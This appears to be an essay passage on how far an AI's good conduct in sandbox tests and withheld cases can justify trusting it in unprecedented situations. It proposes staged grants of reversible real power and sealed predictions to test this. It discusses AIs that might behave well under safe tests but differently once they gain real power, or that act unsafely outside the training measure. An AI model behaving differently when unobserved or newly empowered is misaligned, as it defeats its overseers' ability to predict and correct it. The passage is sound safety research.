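All learning from experience involves some step like this. People appoint judges based on their past decisions and trust them with new cases. A general skill, such as checking whether a description is misleading, may also carry over to new situations more reliably than a verdict about one kind of being. The regress shows that tests can't provide certainty, which is no reason to ignore them. But people have much more experience of how human judges handle new cases than of how AIs do, and they can appeal against a judge's bad decision.

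Understanding how training works could reduce the need for further tests. An engineer doesn't drive every possible lorry over a bridge, because physics gives her reasons to expect it to hold. A model can score well on the measure used in training but act unsafely elsewhere. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* seeks to explain how the training process and a model's inductive biases determine what the model does in new settings. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that researchers can test such a theory only under safe conditions.

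Developers also have some control over W, because they can limit the situations in which an AI acts without permission, as hospitals do with new surgeons. This ends the regress for now by leaving the hardest cases to people, but only if the AI, or somebody watching it, recognises those cases.

### What a pass would mean on each view

Suppose an AI has a clean record in the sandbox, does well on all 20 kinds of withheld cases, and asks when it should. How much a tester can conclude from these results about an unprecedented case depends on which view of human values she accepts.

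Someone who thinks human values give no settled answer in situations so unlike familiar life would care more about the AI's habit of asking than about its clean record, because an AI that recognises an open question is less likely to present its own choice as a fact.

A tester who believes that AIs learn the same concepts people use can conclude more than other testers, and she expects the AI to apply those concepts wherever people could. A consistent failure on one kind of situation withheld from training should also worry her more than it worries them, since her view predicts that a capable learner will rarely fail this way.

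The withheld cases matter most to someone who thinks values carry over only if the AI extends them in a human way. Success on them suggests that the AI will judge a new case as careful people might.

Those who want AIs to leave such cases to people need to know only that an AI will refuse flagrant wrongs and stop when it is unsure. The tests support this only for the kinds of cases they included and for an AI with no more power than it had in the tests. This view therefore depends heavily on the answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

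### What would settle the matter

Researchers could measure whether success on one kind of unfamiliar case predicts success on others. OpenAI's models showed only a weak relation of this kind across evaluations of conduct. If the relation became strong in later models and held across widely different kinds of cases, it would look much safer to extrapolate from cases people can judge to cases they can't. If it stayed weak, an AI's success in some unfamiliar cases would give testers little reason to trust it in an unprecedented one.

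Developers could examine the argument about the first real trial by following Carlsmith's suggestion to study similar changes while mistakes are still harmless. They would test an AI with limited options, publish a prediction of what it would do with more, and then give it a real new power whose misuse they could undo, such as control of a small budget. They would repeat this with larger powers. If the predictions stayed accurate, the change from safe tests to real options would look more like an ordinary engineering problem. If the predictions tended to fail whenever an AI first gained a real power, developers would have good reason not to give an AI powers whose misuse they could not undo. The experiment could not include that final step, so accurate predictions would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument without refuting it.

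For cases that people can't yet judge, researchers could record an AI's answers now, keep them sealed, and compare them with what people think after living with the new situation for some years. The comparison would be informative only if those people agreed with one another. They would also have to be people who hadn't formed their opinions by talking to AIs, or a match with the sealed answers might only show how persuasive the AIs had been.
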